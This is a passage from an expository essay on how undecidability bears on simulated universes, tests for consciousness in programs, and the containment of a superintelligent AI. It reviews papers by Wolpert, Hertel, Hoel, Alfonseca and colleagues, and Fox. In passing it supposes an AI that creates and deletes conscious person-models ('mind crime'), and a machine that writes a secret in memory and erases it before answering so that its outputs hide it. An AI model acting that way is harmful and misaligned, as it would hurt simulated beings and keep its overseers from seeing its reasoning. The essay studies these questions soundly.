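This is a very strong reason to expect that Antihydra never halts, but it isn't a proof. The starting number determines the whole sequence, and nobody has shown that its even and odd terms keep behaving as if they were random. The same difficulty arises in Kurt Mahler's long-standing problem about repeatedly multiplying a number by 3/2. According to Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, no known mathematical technique seems able to settle whether the machine halts.

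Researchers call machines like this "cryptids". In February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) listed several others that probably run forever and a larger number that probably halt. It gave one machine an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of falling into a repeating pattern. If a machine does halt, running it to the end proves that, but the run may be far too long for anyone to carry out.

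### Can a checker succeed for most programs?

A checker that fails on some programs might still work on nearly all of them. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that a checker can quickly decide halting for a certain set of Turing machine programs. The share of all n-state programs that belong to this set approaches 100% as n grows.

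The proof relies on a tape with a left edge, where the head starts. The run ends if the head falls off. In a randomly chosen program, the first move is equally likely to be left or right, so the head falls off immediately in about half of all programs. As long as the machine keeps entering states it has not used before, each move is like a new coin toss. A head moving this way will fall off with probability 1, and when there are enough states, it will almost always do so before the machine reuses one. The checker therefore only has to run the program until the head falls off or a state repeats, which takes at most about n steps.

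The checker succeeds on most programs because most programs crash early. This helps little with simulations, which people write to keep running. The argument also fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the tape then has no edge for the program to fall off. Some programs are easy to check with either kind of tape because they have no rule that leads to the halting state, so they can never reach it. Their share approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%.

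Whether "most programs" are easy can also depend on how we number them. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) defines a set of positive whole numbers as almost decidable if a checker can decide membership on some decidable set of density one, meaning a set whose share of the numbers from 1 to N approaches 100% as N grows. Two numbering schemes give opposite results for the same underlying programs:

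- Let the number 2ᵏ stand for program k, and let every number that is not a power of 2 stand for a program that halts at once. Powers of 2 become extremely rare among large numbers, so a checker can answer correctly for almost every number.
- Let every number of the form 2ᵏ × (an odd number) stand for program k. Half of all numbers then stand for program 0, a quarter for program 1, an eighth for program 2, and so on. Any set of density one must include some number for each program. If a checker could decide halting on such a set, we could take any program, search for one of its numbers in the set and read off the answer. That would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

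A programming language that ignores everything after an "end" marker behaves like the second scheme. Any text can be added after a program's marker, so copies of each program make up a fixed share, however small, of all long texts. Every checker therefore fails to decide halting for a share of texts that does not shrink to zero as the texts get longer.

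## What can be known about a simulated universe from outside or inside it?

Someone who runs a simulation can read its code and inspect any of its states. An inhabitant of the simulated world could observe only what that world's laws allow, but might build a computer and use it to study the world or the machine that runs the simulation. The simulation hypothesis is that we are such inhabitants and our universe is a program on someone else's computer. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives the hypothesis a precise mathematical form so that theorems about programs can apply to it.

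### Universes with computers inside them

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and an environment, which is everything else. Time passes in whole steps. If the environment starts in state w₀ and the computer's memory starts with contents n₀, a function g gives the state of both at any later step t:

g(t, w₀, n₀) = (wₜ, nₜ).

The memory always holds a finite string of bits, but it can grow without limit. A "universe" can also be part of a larger one, such as an isolated region containing a laptop.

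Wolpert then defines two theses, each of which may be true of some universes and false of others:

- The physical Church-Turing thesis holds for a universe if g is computable, so that a program can calculate the universe's state at any step from its starting state.
- The reverse physical Church-Turing thesis holds if the universe's computer can run any program. More exactly, for every program and every input on which it halts, some starting state of the universe leads to the program's output appearing in the computer's memory.

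He doesn't assume that either is true of our universe. He asks what follows when they hold.

Universe V simulates universe V′ if, for any starting state of V′ and any number of steps, V can be set up so that its computer eventually holds the resulting state of V′ and keeps it. A program must also be able to compute the set-up and the waiting time. A universe that satisfies the reverse thesis has a computer that can run every program, and the laws of a universe that satisfies the physical Church-Turing thesis amount to a program, so the first universe can simulate the second. If several universes satisfy both theses, each can simulate all the others.

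This definition is very easy to satisfy. Even a universe in which nothing ever changes could count as simulating V′, because whoever sets it up could calculate the required state of V′ beforehand and write it into the computer's memory. The computer itself would do no work. Wolpert also has a stricter, "pristine" version of the reverse thesis, in which the computer starts with only the program and must get the input from its environment. The unchanging universe fails this version because its memory can't change to take in the input.

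### Can a universe simulate itself?

Wolpert proves that a universe can contain an exact simulation of itself, even though the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem. By this theorem, for any computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e that outputs Q(x, e) for every input x. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it already had access to its own finished text.

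To apply the theorem, choose a step t and let Q(w₀, n) be g(t, w₀, n), the state that the universe reaches at step t if its computer starts with program n. The theorem then provides a program n* such that

n*(w₀) = g(t, w₀, n*).

If the pristine thesis holds, someone can load n* into the computer and let it read the environment's starting state. The computer will eventually output the state of the whole universe at step t, including its own. A different t generally requires a different program.

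A computer inside the universe it simulates cannot predict that universe's state at step t, because it can only finish computing that state after step t. If it finished by step t, its memory at that step would have to contain a description of both the environment and that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

Wolpert gives an example of how a computer can avoid the endless regress. The computer records the environment's starting state and then only counts to t. This makes its own state at step t easy to describe, so it only has to calculate the environment's state. Wolpert considers this a mild form of cheating. In a version where the computer does more work, it calculates the universe's state at one moment, then the state at the moment when it finished that calculation, and so on, so it is always one stage behind.

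Wolpert argues that if our universe were like this, there would be two identical instances of us, and no experiment could tell us which one we were. He also uses the result against a popular argument that each level of simulation must be weaker than the one above, so a chain of simulations must end. Aaronson argues in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that a computer has to fit inside its universe, so the universes it simulates should need fewer bits and operations to describe.

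The disagreement arises because Wolpert's computers can always get more memory. In a universe with finitely many possible states, a computer that is only part of that universe has too few states to represent every possible state of the whole. Aaronson's point therefore holds for exact simulations of such a universe from any starting state.

### Which universes can simulate which?

Rice's theorem rules out checkers for non-trivial semantic properties of programs, and Wolpert uses it to derive a list of undecidable questions. No checker can determine which universes a fixed universe V can simulate, or which universes can simulate a fixed V′. It is also undecidable which universes satisfy the reverse thesis, which can simulate themselves, and which can do so correctly up to a given step but not at every later one.

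Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle all programs. The program for a universe's laws, however, must be total, meaning that it halts on every input, because a universe has a state at every step. Rice's theorem also requires at least one program that lacks the property in question. Wolpert's example for the first result is a program that never halts on some inputs, so it doesn't describe a universe. The checker he rules out would have to recognise which programs describe universes before it could sort them, and recognising total programs is already harder than the halting problem.

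Suppose instead that the checker only ever receives genuine universes. Some of the questions then become easy:

- If V can run any program, it can simulate every genuine universe, so the answer is always "yes".
- Wolpert also lists the question of whether a universe goes from one given state to another in a given time, with V able to simulate that stretch of its history. A checker can run the universe's laws for that long and compare the result. Whether V's computer can produce that particular final state is a single yes-or-no fact, so the right answer can be part of the checker.

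Whether a universe can simulate itself remains undecidable, but showing this needs a different proof. The proof starts with a universe that has a fully capable computer and an environment with at least two possible states. For any machine M and input x, it adds a law that if M halts on x within t steps, the computer's memory is blank at step t. A program can always check whether M halts within t steps, so the new universe is still a genuine one.

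If M never halts on x, the extra law never takes effect, and the universe can simulate itself. If M halts, the memory is blank from then on, however the universe was set up. The computer can't keep a record of anything, so the universe can't simulate itself. A checker for self-simulation would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction shows that no checker can determine which genuine universes can simulate a given V′, as long as V′ has more than one possible state.

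A fully capable computer elsewhere could certainly simulate any genuine universe, but it is hard to find out whether that universe's computer will keep working.

Wolpert suggests that our universe may be simulating itself accurately now but will stop doing so at some future time, when the simulated and simulating versions of us will begin to differ. He concludes from his list that we "can never be sure" that this is not the case. This does not follow, because the theorem only rules out a single checker that works for a whole class of universes, and ours is just one universe. The halting problem is also undecidable, yet mathematicians settled it for every five-state Turing machine. If we knew our universe's laws and could prove that its computer would keep working, Kleene's theorem would give us a program and a proof that its output for step t was correct.

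A weaker claim does follow, which is that for any axioms that prove only true statements and whose proofs a program can list, some universes can simulate themselves although the axioms can't prove it. Otherwise, the axioms could prove that M never halts in every case where this is true, and we could solve the halting problem by searching for such a proof while also running M. Wolpert's argument doesn't show that ours is one of these universes. A more ordinary reason for doubt is that observation can't make us certain of our universe's exact laws.

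### A simulation that nobody can read

Even people with full access to a simulation might be unable to tell what is happening in it. Wolpert's example uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first. The result is also encrypted, but anyone with the key can decrypt it and get the same answer an ordinary calculation would have given.

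Suppose some beings run an encrypted simulation of a universe and then lose the key. The simulation still runs correctly, but its memory looks like random noise to them. Its inhabitants notice nothing, since their history follows the same laws as it would in an unencrypted run. If a valley in that world flooded, only the inhabitants would know. The beings and the inhabitants could even be the same people, if they ran an encrypted simulation of their own universe and lost the key.

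Encryption makes a simulation's results hard to read in practice, but this has nothing to do with undecidability. Wolpert accepts that the beings running the simulation could still read the results with an enormous amount of computation. If they had kept the original program and starting state, they could also run the simulation again without encryption.

Wolpert's suggestion that the laws of our own universe might really be pure noise seems too strong. Encryption makes the record of a run look random, but as he notes, if a short program can generate the run, the encrypted record still has a short description. A truly random sequence has no description much shorter than itself.

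The example also fits poorly with his definition of simulation, which requires the computer to end up holding the simulated state in a fixed code. An encrypted state doesn't meet this requirement until someone decrypts it. If any decoding were allowed, however complicated, the decoder could do all the computation, as the person who set up the frozen universe did.

### What could inhabitants learn about their simulator?

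*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (Wilson, Dickey and colleagues, 2022) studies what a simulated machine can find out about the machine that runs it. The paper calls the outer machine global and the simulated one local. The global machine's tape contains a description of the local machine, the local machine's own tape, and scratch space that the local machine can never read. The local clock advances only when the global machine finishes an update. If updates finish at global steps 1 and 10, nine global steps pass during one local tick.

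The paper argues that the local machine can't compute how much time or memory the global machine uses between ticks unless it queries the global machine. The proof is that these quantities depend on what the global tape contains between ticks, when the local machine can't read it. From within the local machine, all the changes in an update happen at once.

Wilson and colleagues describe these problems as undecidable "in the same sense as the Halting problem", but the obstacle is different because the local machine only lacks information, and someone outside can find the answer by counting steps. A simulator that takes nine steps per tick and one that takes ninety can produce the same local history, so nothing in that history could reveal which of them is running.

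The local machine could do the calculation too if it were powerful enough and inhabitants somehow knew the simulator's program and starting data. They could then run their own copy of the simulator and count its steps between two past ticks. Kleene's theorem removes the worry that this copy would have to include the computer they were using. The paper's result is therefore best understood as a limit on what inhabitants can observe, which no longer applies if they learn enough about the simulator by other means.

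The paper treats errors separately. If inhabitants know a law and the exact state it applies to, they can repeat the calculation and detect errors from any shortcuts the simulator took. But if their instruments only narrow the state down to a range, they can't detect an error when the result fits some state in that range. They may not know the true law either. Physicists infer laws from what they observe, so they could mistake a consistent approximation for the true law.

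The paper bases its "relative" thesis about quantum physics on this point. As far as anyone knows, the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate some quantum systems grows exponentially with their size. An ordinary computer could still be running our universe, because the simulator could take any amount of time between ticks and the inhabitants would see each quantum process finish on time. Quantum computers inside a simulated world could therefore outperform that world's ordinary computers even if the simulator was itself an ordinary computer. This seems right, provided that the simulator has enough time and memory and that its rounding errors stay too small to detect.

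Wilson and colleagues also conjecture that it is undecidable whether our universe is a simulation. In the technical sense, the question is trivially decidable, like any single yes-or-no question. Their concern is whether we could ever find out, which depends on the available evidence. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement of Wolpert's paper, *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), states that his framework offers no experimental tests or predictions. Aaronson jokes that he would have to reconsider if the Windows "Blue Screen of Death" appeared across the sky. Otherwise, he thinks the closest question science could hope to answer is whether a computer can simulate the final theory of physics.

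### Does undecidability show that our universe is not a simulation?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to have settled the matter. They conclude that our universe is "definitely not a simulation". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A computable theory of quantum gravity would consist of a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving results from them. It would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic.
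2. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that any such theory leaves some true statements unprovable.
3. A complete account of the universe must cover those truths as well, so it needs something that no algorithm can supply. The paper adds an "external truth predicate", which marks statements as true without deriving them by any algorithm.
4. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave out this part of reality.

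In *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), Redden replies that the argument confuses proving facts about a world with running it. For example, a computer can calculate the next step of the Game of Life without determining whether the pattern will die out. Redden argues that showing that no algorithm could simulate our universe would require evidence of hypercomputation in nature, meaning a physical process that solves a problem no Turing machine can solve, and nobody has found one.

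This reply is convincing. A simulation doesn't leave out the truths that its programmer can't prove. If a Life pattern never dies out, it never dies out when a laptop runs it either, whether or not any axioms can prove this. The argument goes wrong at step 3, which treats a gap in what a theory can prove as if something were missing from the world. Faizal and colleagues assume what they need to show when they say that the truth predicate would be "actualized in nature".

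They offer undecidable problems in physics as evidence. For example, no algorithm can determine in general whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. Wolpert cites the same kind of result and points out that no experiment could measure the undecidable properties. These properties are therefore compatible with a universe in which a program can calculate every measurable outcome.

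The paper also misstates a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Chaitin showed that there is some bound such that a theory can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Faizal and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a theory can't decide any statement above a certain complexity. But if s is a very long random string, the statement "s = s" is about as complex as s itself and is trivial to prove.

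Discovering hypercomputation in nature would not rule out a simulation. Aaronson argues that a universe with uncomputable physics could be running inside a larger universe whose physics is also uncomputable. The discovery would, however, show that no Turing machine could be simulating us exactly. Wolpert's theorems would then not apply to the simulator, since he assumes that neither universe can compute more than a Turing machine can.

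## Can a test tell whether a program would contain a conscious mind before it is run?

Astronomers predict a planet's position by calculating how a simplified model of it moves. An AI could predict people in a similar way, but an accurate model of a person has to reproduce much of that person's thinking. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Nonperson Predicates* that the most accurate model might be detailed enough to be a person itself. If asked whether it was conscious, it would answer "yes" for much the same reasons as the person it modeled.

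An AI might try out millions of these models and delete each one that made a wrong prediction. If the models were people, this would amount to unintended killing on an enormous scale. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that the AI could store the models instead of deleting them. That might prevent the deaths, but not any suffering while the models were running.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this kind of harm "mind crime" (also written "mindcrime"). Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use the term for an AI creating conscious or otherwise morally significant beings within its own mind and abusing them. One example in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations.

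Running a program to find out whether it contains a person could create the person we want to avoid creating, so we would need a test that can tell from the program's text. The test would only need to rule out consciousness, since a program that contains nothing conscious contains no person.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem seems to show that no such test can always give the right answer. Formal Philosophy's *Consciousness, computationalism, and Rice's theorem* (2026), an online tutorial, sets out the premises that this argument needs:

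- Consciousness is a property of computations.
- If two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, either both are conscious or neither is.
- Some programs are conscious and some are not.

If all three are true, consciousness is a non-trivial semantic property, so no checker can decide it for every program. Interviewing the programs would not help, because a fixed set of questions with an automatic way of grading the answers would itself be a checker if it always gave the right verdict.

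There are good reasons to doubt the second premise. A vast lookup table could imitate a person in any conversation up to a certain length by storing a reply to every possible sequence of remarks, but few people would call it conscious. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) discusses a less extreme case, in which a neural network whose signals loop back is "unfolded" into one whose signals only travel forwards, with the same inputs and outputs. Under integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on a system's causal structure, the first network can have some consciousness while the second has none. If consciousness depends on internal structure in this way, it is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not apply.

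If the program outputs the simulation's full state at every step, whether the river valley floods is a semantic property, meaning that it depends only on the program's input-output behavior. But a program that only read out a stored recording of a mind's history would produce the same outputs as one that computed the history.

The premise that a trait depends only on a program's inputs and outputs is more natural for some traits than for consciousness. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to one such trait, whether an "intelligent moral machine" could compute a given function.

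### A reduction that allows for internal structure

Even without Rice's theorem, we can try to reduce the halting problem to the detection of consciousness. Suppose A is a program that is certainly conscious when it runs. Given any machine M and input x, we can write a program that runs M on x and starts A only if M halts. The clerk's room doesn't work for this reduction, because the clerk is conscious whether or not the machine on the sheet halts.

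If a detector answers "no" for this program, M never halts. But Hertel (2025) points out in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* that a "yes" is ambiguous. M could be any machine, including one that simulates a mind forever, so the detector might be responding to M rather than A.

We can close this gap by replacing M with a search that is too simple to be conscious. Take an equation such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, where x, y and z must be whole numbers, positive or negative. It has a solution, but the numbers that mathematicians found in 2019 have 17 digits each. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. The reduction then works as follows:

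1. Take any equation of this kind.
2. Write a program that tries every combination of whole numbers in turn and starts A if one of them solves the equation.
3. Give the program's text to the detector, without running the program.
4. If the detector outputs "yes", the equation has a solution. If it outputs "no", there is none.

A perfect detector would therefore do what Matiyasevich proved impossible. This argument works whether consciousness depends on outputs or on internal structure. It assumes only that some program is conscious when it runs and that a search using addition and multiplication is not.

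The search will eventually try numbers long enough to encode a mind's entire history, but so will a program that merely counts upwards. If reaching those numbers were enough for a program to contain a mind, the counting program would contain every possible mind.

One could also deny that a program like A exists. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) argues that consciousness cannot be a Turing computation, and that if it is a computation at all, it must be a "mortal" one, Geoffrey Hinton's term for a computation inseparable from the particular hardware running it. If no ordinary program can be conscious, or if every program is, as some panpsychists might say, the property is trivial and easy to detect.

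### Hertel's theorems

Hertel tries to prove results about detecting consciousness without defining it exactly. He makes these assumptions:

- Some computations produce consciousness and others do not, and it is either present or absent.
- Simple programs, such as spreadsheets and the routine steps of a reduction, are not conscious.
- A simulation of a conscious computation is also conscious.

He defines a detector as a Turing machine that takes a program and an input and always correctly outputs whether the program is conscious at any point while running on that input. His main theorem is that any detector must itself be capable of being conscious.

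The proof is the diagonal argument for the halting problem, with consciousness in place of halting. If a detector D is never conscious, we can build a program that runs D on the program's own code. The program stops if D outputs "yes" and runs a short conscious routine if D outputs "no", so D is wrong either way. The proof assumes D is unconscious because the program runs D, and if D were conscious, "yes" could be correct.

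Prok (2016), in *Life, The Mind, and Everything*, gave the same argument earlier and noticed the same exception. He also concluded that if conscious programs are possible, some of them can't be proved to be conscious. This does not follow. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, yet every program that halts can be proved to halt by running it to the end.

Hertel suggests that it may take a conscious detector to recognise consciousness ("one to know one"), but he also conjectures that such a detector is impossible. The reduction from equations proves this from his own assumptions. Trying whole numbers one after another is the kind of simple computation that he counts as unconscious. A conscious detector would still be a Turing machine, and no Turing machine can determine which equations have solutions.

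Hertel's other theorems concern whether a program becomes conscious within n steps. He proves that a detector for this can exist if consciousness obeys physical laws and a simulation can report which laws came into play. The detector simulates a physical computer running the program for n steps and reports whether the laws governing consciousness were involved. The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Hertel accepts that building such a detector would require solving the "hard problem" of how matter gives rise to experience.

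Even then, the detector would not help prevent mindcrime, because under Hertel's third assumption, simulating a conscious program creates the consciousness the detector is meant to detect.

Hertel also proves that no unconscious detector can answer the question within n − χ − p steps (roughly n), where χ is the length of the shortest conscious routine and p covers some overhead. He sees signs of an extreme threshold, at which losing a few steps makes a solvable problem unsolvable. His theorems do not support this, because his successful detector has no time limit, and simulating the physics of a computer would take far more than n steps.

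For any fixed n, there is an unconscious detector that can tell whether a program would contain a conscious mind within its first n steps, if the detector may take longer than n steps. In n steps, a machine can visit only a limited number of squares on its tape and use only a limited part of its rules. There are therefore finitely many cases, apart from differences in labelling, and a table could contain all the right answers. Looking up an answer would not create a conscious mind. But nobody knows how to fill in the table, which would require a theory of consciousness.

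### A test that may answer "don't know"

Yudkowsky defines a nonperson predicate as a test that must output 1 for every person but may output either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 means "definitely not a person" and a 1 means "don't know". Like many tools for checking software, the test must be sound but need not be complete. When a commenter on his essay compared the problem to the halting problem, another replied that we can also have "nonhalting predicates", which output either "doesn't halt" or "I don't know".

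Such a test can even handle some of the equation programs. For example, 4x²y − 6z = 7 has no whole-number solution, because the left side is always even and the right side is odd. A checker can approve programs whose equations fit this pattern and answer "don't know" for all the others. We could add rules to approve more programs. Yudkowsky allows any number of predicates, since a 0 from any one of them is enough to approve a program.

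A sound test will leave infinitely many harmless programs unapproved, however many rules we add. If it missed only finitely many of the equation programs that never start A, we could add those to the test by hand. We could then determine whether any given equation has a solution by running the test while also searching for a solution, but no algorithm can do this for every equation.

It would not matter much if the test failed to approve some harmless programs, as long as it approved enough useful ones. A test that always answers "don't know" is trivially sound because it is never wrong, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had no non-trivial nonperson predicate. One candidate would approve any program with no loops and fewer than a hundred basic instructions, because such a program can't carry out more than a hundred steps. Bostrom and Shulman support this rule by holding that significant degrees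 of consciousness require significant computation. But they also note that many existing theories, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree.

A hundred instructions are far too few to model a person, though. The AI needs models that can predict what people will say, including about their own experiences, and these are the models most likely to be people. Leaving out detail may not prevent this. Yudkowsky argues that an abstract element of a model is still part of a running computation, and that the computation as a whole may be sentient.

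The test also can't rely on what a program is supposed to be about. A rule that approved every Game of Life simulation would approve patterns that build a computer and run a mind on it. Encryption could also hide a mind, as in Wolpert's example. An AI that searches for the most accurate model the test will approve is likely to find the test's mistakes, because a person whom the test failed to recognise would make a very accurate model.

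### Could a test approve every program that doesn't learn?

Hoel's paper would provide a much more useful test if its main argument were correct. It concerns large language models that do not learn once people are using them. For any such model, there is a lookup table with the same inputs and outputs. Hoel argues that a theory that counts the language model as conscious has two options:

- If it also counts the table as conscious, it can only be relying on their shared behaviour. Researchers judge whether something is conscious by its behaviour too, so no experiment could ever refute the theory.
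- If it does not count the table as conscious, its verdict changes when we replace the model with the table, although the behavioural evidence stays the same. Hoel treats this mismatch as a refutation.

He concludes that these language models are not conscious. He thinks theories based on continual learning can avoid the problem, so humans may still be conscious. If he is right, a checker could rule out consciousness in a language model by confirming that nothing in it changes from one use to the next.

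Hoel's argument is not safe enough for a nonperson predicate, which must never classify a person as a nonperson. Hoel assumes that a testable and informative theory of consciousness exists. He acknowledges that without this assumption, his argument shows only that no such theory is available for these models. They might still be conscious. It is also unclear why the argument should apply only to systems that do not learn, since a larger lookup table, with an entry for every possible history of experiences, could imitate a learner for any fixed length of time.

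### Testing the test

A test might also create a person while examining a program, even if it never ran the program directly, because a detailed enough analysis might have to work out what a simulated person would think next. The economist Robin Hanson asked why people had to solve this problem instead of leaving it to the AI. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would first have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious".

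We could use a second test to check whether the first is safe to run, but the second would need checking too, and so on. Applying the first test to its own text does not help, because that means running it before we know it is safe.

Hertel argues that if a detector has to be conscious, a different regress follows, because we would need a second detector to confirm that the first is conscious, a third to check the second, and so on. But to trust a detector, we would need a proof that its answers are correct, and we could have that proof without knowing whether the detector is conscious.

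The regress of safety checks can stop at a test simple enough for people to understand everything it does on any input. For example, a test that counts a program's instructions and looks for loops is very unlikely to create a conscious mind. But a test that simple would have to return "don't know" for almost any realistic model of a person, since the model would need loops to keep a conversation going.

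## Does undecidability rule out verifying how a simulated mind will behave?

Even if we knew a program contained a mind, we would still want to know what it would do. People have mostly asked this about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, because a wrong prediction about one could be disastrous. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave the best-known negative answer in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021; earlier version posted in 2016). They argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because no program can always tell whether another program will harm people.

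### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world through its outputs. To contain the machine, a controller must block R whenever running it on D would harm humans, and let it run otherwise. The controller therefore has to solve the "harming problem" of deciding whether R will do harm when it runs on D. This requires a checker, Harm(R, D), that always stops with the right answer.

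The proof that no such checker exists works like the clerk and the lever. Suppose that an operation called HarmHumans certainly harms people and takes a finite time. For any Turing machine T and input I, a program called HaltHarm does the following:

1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone.
2. If that run finishes, it carries out HarmHumans.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I, so a harm checker would solve the halting problem.

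The proof needs only one act that everyone agrees is harmful, so a better definition of harm would not get around it. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a checker would have to simulate R in isolation. A checker might instead read R's code and reason about it, but the proof rules out a perfect checker of either kind.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar impossibility result for an AI system that checks whether programs enter harmful states. The proof assumes that the AI never enters such states itself, much as Hertel's proof assumed that a consciousness detector was not conscious. HaltHarm doesn't need this assumption because it never runs the checker.

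### The extra assumption about superintelligence

The proof so far does not concern minds, since HaltHarm need not be intelligent. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add the assumption that, because R and the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine and the language of R must include HarmHumans. They infer that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

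This assumption is too weak to support the conclusion. The ability to run any program makes R's harmfulness undecidable only if R's harmful acts depend on how those runs turn out. A second clerk could work through whatever rules are on the sheet but have a program with no instruction for touching the lever. This clerk can simulate a universal machine as well as the first can, yet we know the second will never pull the lever. Similarly, a language can include HarmHumans even if a particular program written in it never uses it.

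It is true, more narrowly, that no checker could predict a superintelligence's behaviour on every input if it would do harm exactly when a computation someone gave it halted. That would be a strange disposition, and intelligence alone doesn't imply it.

The requirement that the controller let every harmless program run is also very strict. A practical controller could instead be sound but incomplete, like a nonperson predicate, and block any program it could not verify as harmless.

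Publicity for the paper went further than the theorem. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". In places, the paper makes narrower claims, noting that some programs are predictable and that the result only rules out a single algorithm that works for every instance of the problem.

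### The reply from Cambridge

A few weeks after the paper was published, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. For example, we can easily predict the behavior of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

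CSER also rejects the extra assumption, because designers could build an AI that did not run arbitrary programs as subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, but people choose which ones to carry out and have reasons for their choices. CSER accepts that AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

The central point is right, but CSER goes too far in adding that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra, which turned up in the search through six-state Turing machines, shows that very hard cases can arise without anyone trying to create them, though someone may yet prove whether it halts.

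AI systems now routinely write programs and submit them for execution, which also makes it harder to keep an AI from running unfamiliar ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether each of these programs may run. The gatekeeper doesn't know in advance which programs will arrive, so verifying one AI may involve verifying many programs that its designers never saw. But the gatekeeper can refuse any program that nobody has shown to be safe.

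Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of CSER's reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but doubt that this would help with a superintelligence, which would use a language that can express any computation and take the state of the world as its input. The choice of language matters little, since someone could write the "I am not dangerous" program in the same language. The range of inputs is a more serious difficulty, because a guarantee has to cover every situation the machine might encounter. But a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as a proof that a program correctly adds 1 to any number.

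### A mouse and a trap

Suppose we want to know whether a mouse called Crumbs will walk into a humane trap. We could try to write a program that simulates Crumbs, the room and the trap, and then give this program to a checker.

Rice's theorem implies that for every checker, there is some program on which it gives a wrong answer or none, but that program need not be the one we want to check. The diagonal argument, for example, builds a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Crumbs knows nothing about our checker and couldn't work through its code, so this construction gives us no reason to expect the checker to fail on Crumbs.

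The question about Crumbs also has a time limit, since we want to know what the mouse will do tonight, or perhaps this year. A checker can therefore answer it by running the simulation up to the deadline. Making the simulation accurate enough might be very difficult, but that is a problem of measurement and computing power.

### Does a speed requirement make a difference?

People still draw sweeping conclusions from Rice's theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to alignment properties, which concern whether an AI behaves as people want it to. The paper infers that no non-trivial alignment property of a fully general AI is decidable, because safety is about what a system does and not about its source code.

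The physicist Matthew Fox had already challenged this kind of premise in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, and Fox doubts that intelligence is one. He suggests that people would have found ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, however impressive the answers were.

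Fox conjectures that every intelligent machine meets a computable time limit that depends on the length of the input. If so, adding enough useless loops to an intelligent machine's program would slow it past the limit without changing its outputs, and the slowed copy would not count as intelligent. Intelligence would then be a syntactic property, so Rice's theorem would not apply.

Fox makes similar arguments about morality and containment. A self-driving bus full of schoolchildren may have less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car, so a machine that always thinks for too long can't be moral. A machine might also write a secret in its memory and erase it before answering. Its outputs wouldn't reveal the secret, but anyone watching the memory could have read it.

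Fox is right that Rice's theorem can't settle these cases by itself, but the theorem about harm doesn't depend on it. Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem directly to the harming problem, and mention Rice's theorem only afterwards, when they argue that we may be unable to recognise a superintelligence. Fox accepts that if containment only means never producing a harmful output, it is a semantic property and therefore undecidable.

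A direct reduction also works for intelligence, even with a speed requirement. Suppose that A is an intelligent program that answers well within the time limit. Given any machine M and input x, we can write a program B that does the following when it receives a question n characters long:

1. B runs M on x for n steps.
2. If M has not halted by then, B answers the question as A would.
3. If M has halted, B outputs nonsense.

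If M never halts, B gives the same answers as A, only slightly later, so it is intelligent. If M halts after k steps, B answers every question of at least k characters with nonsense. A checker for intelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, assuming that a machine can be intelligent despite a short delay but not if it answers all long questions with nonsense.

Someone could reject the second condition because k might be so large that nobody could ask a question that long, and B would seem intelligent to everyone who met it. But if only questions up to some fixed length matter, there are finitely many of them, and each has a deadline. We could in principle decide whether a machine was intelligent by testing it on all of them, if we had a reliable way to grade the answers.

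### Problems in the theory of traits

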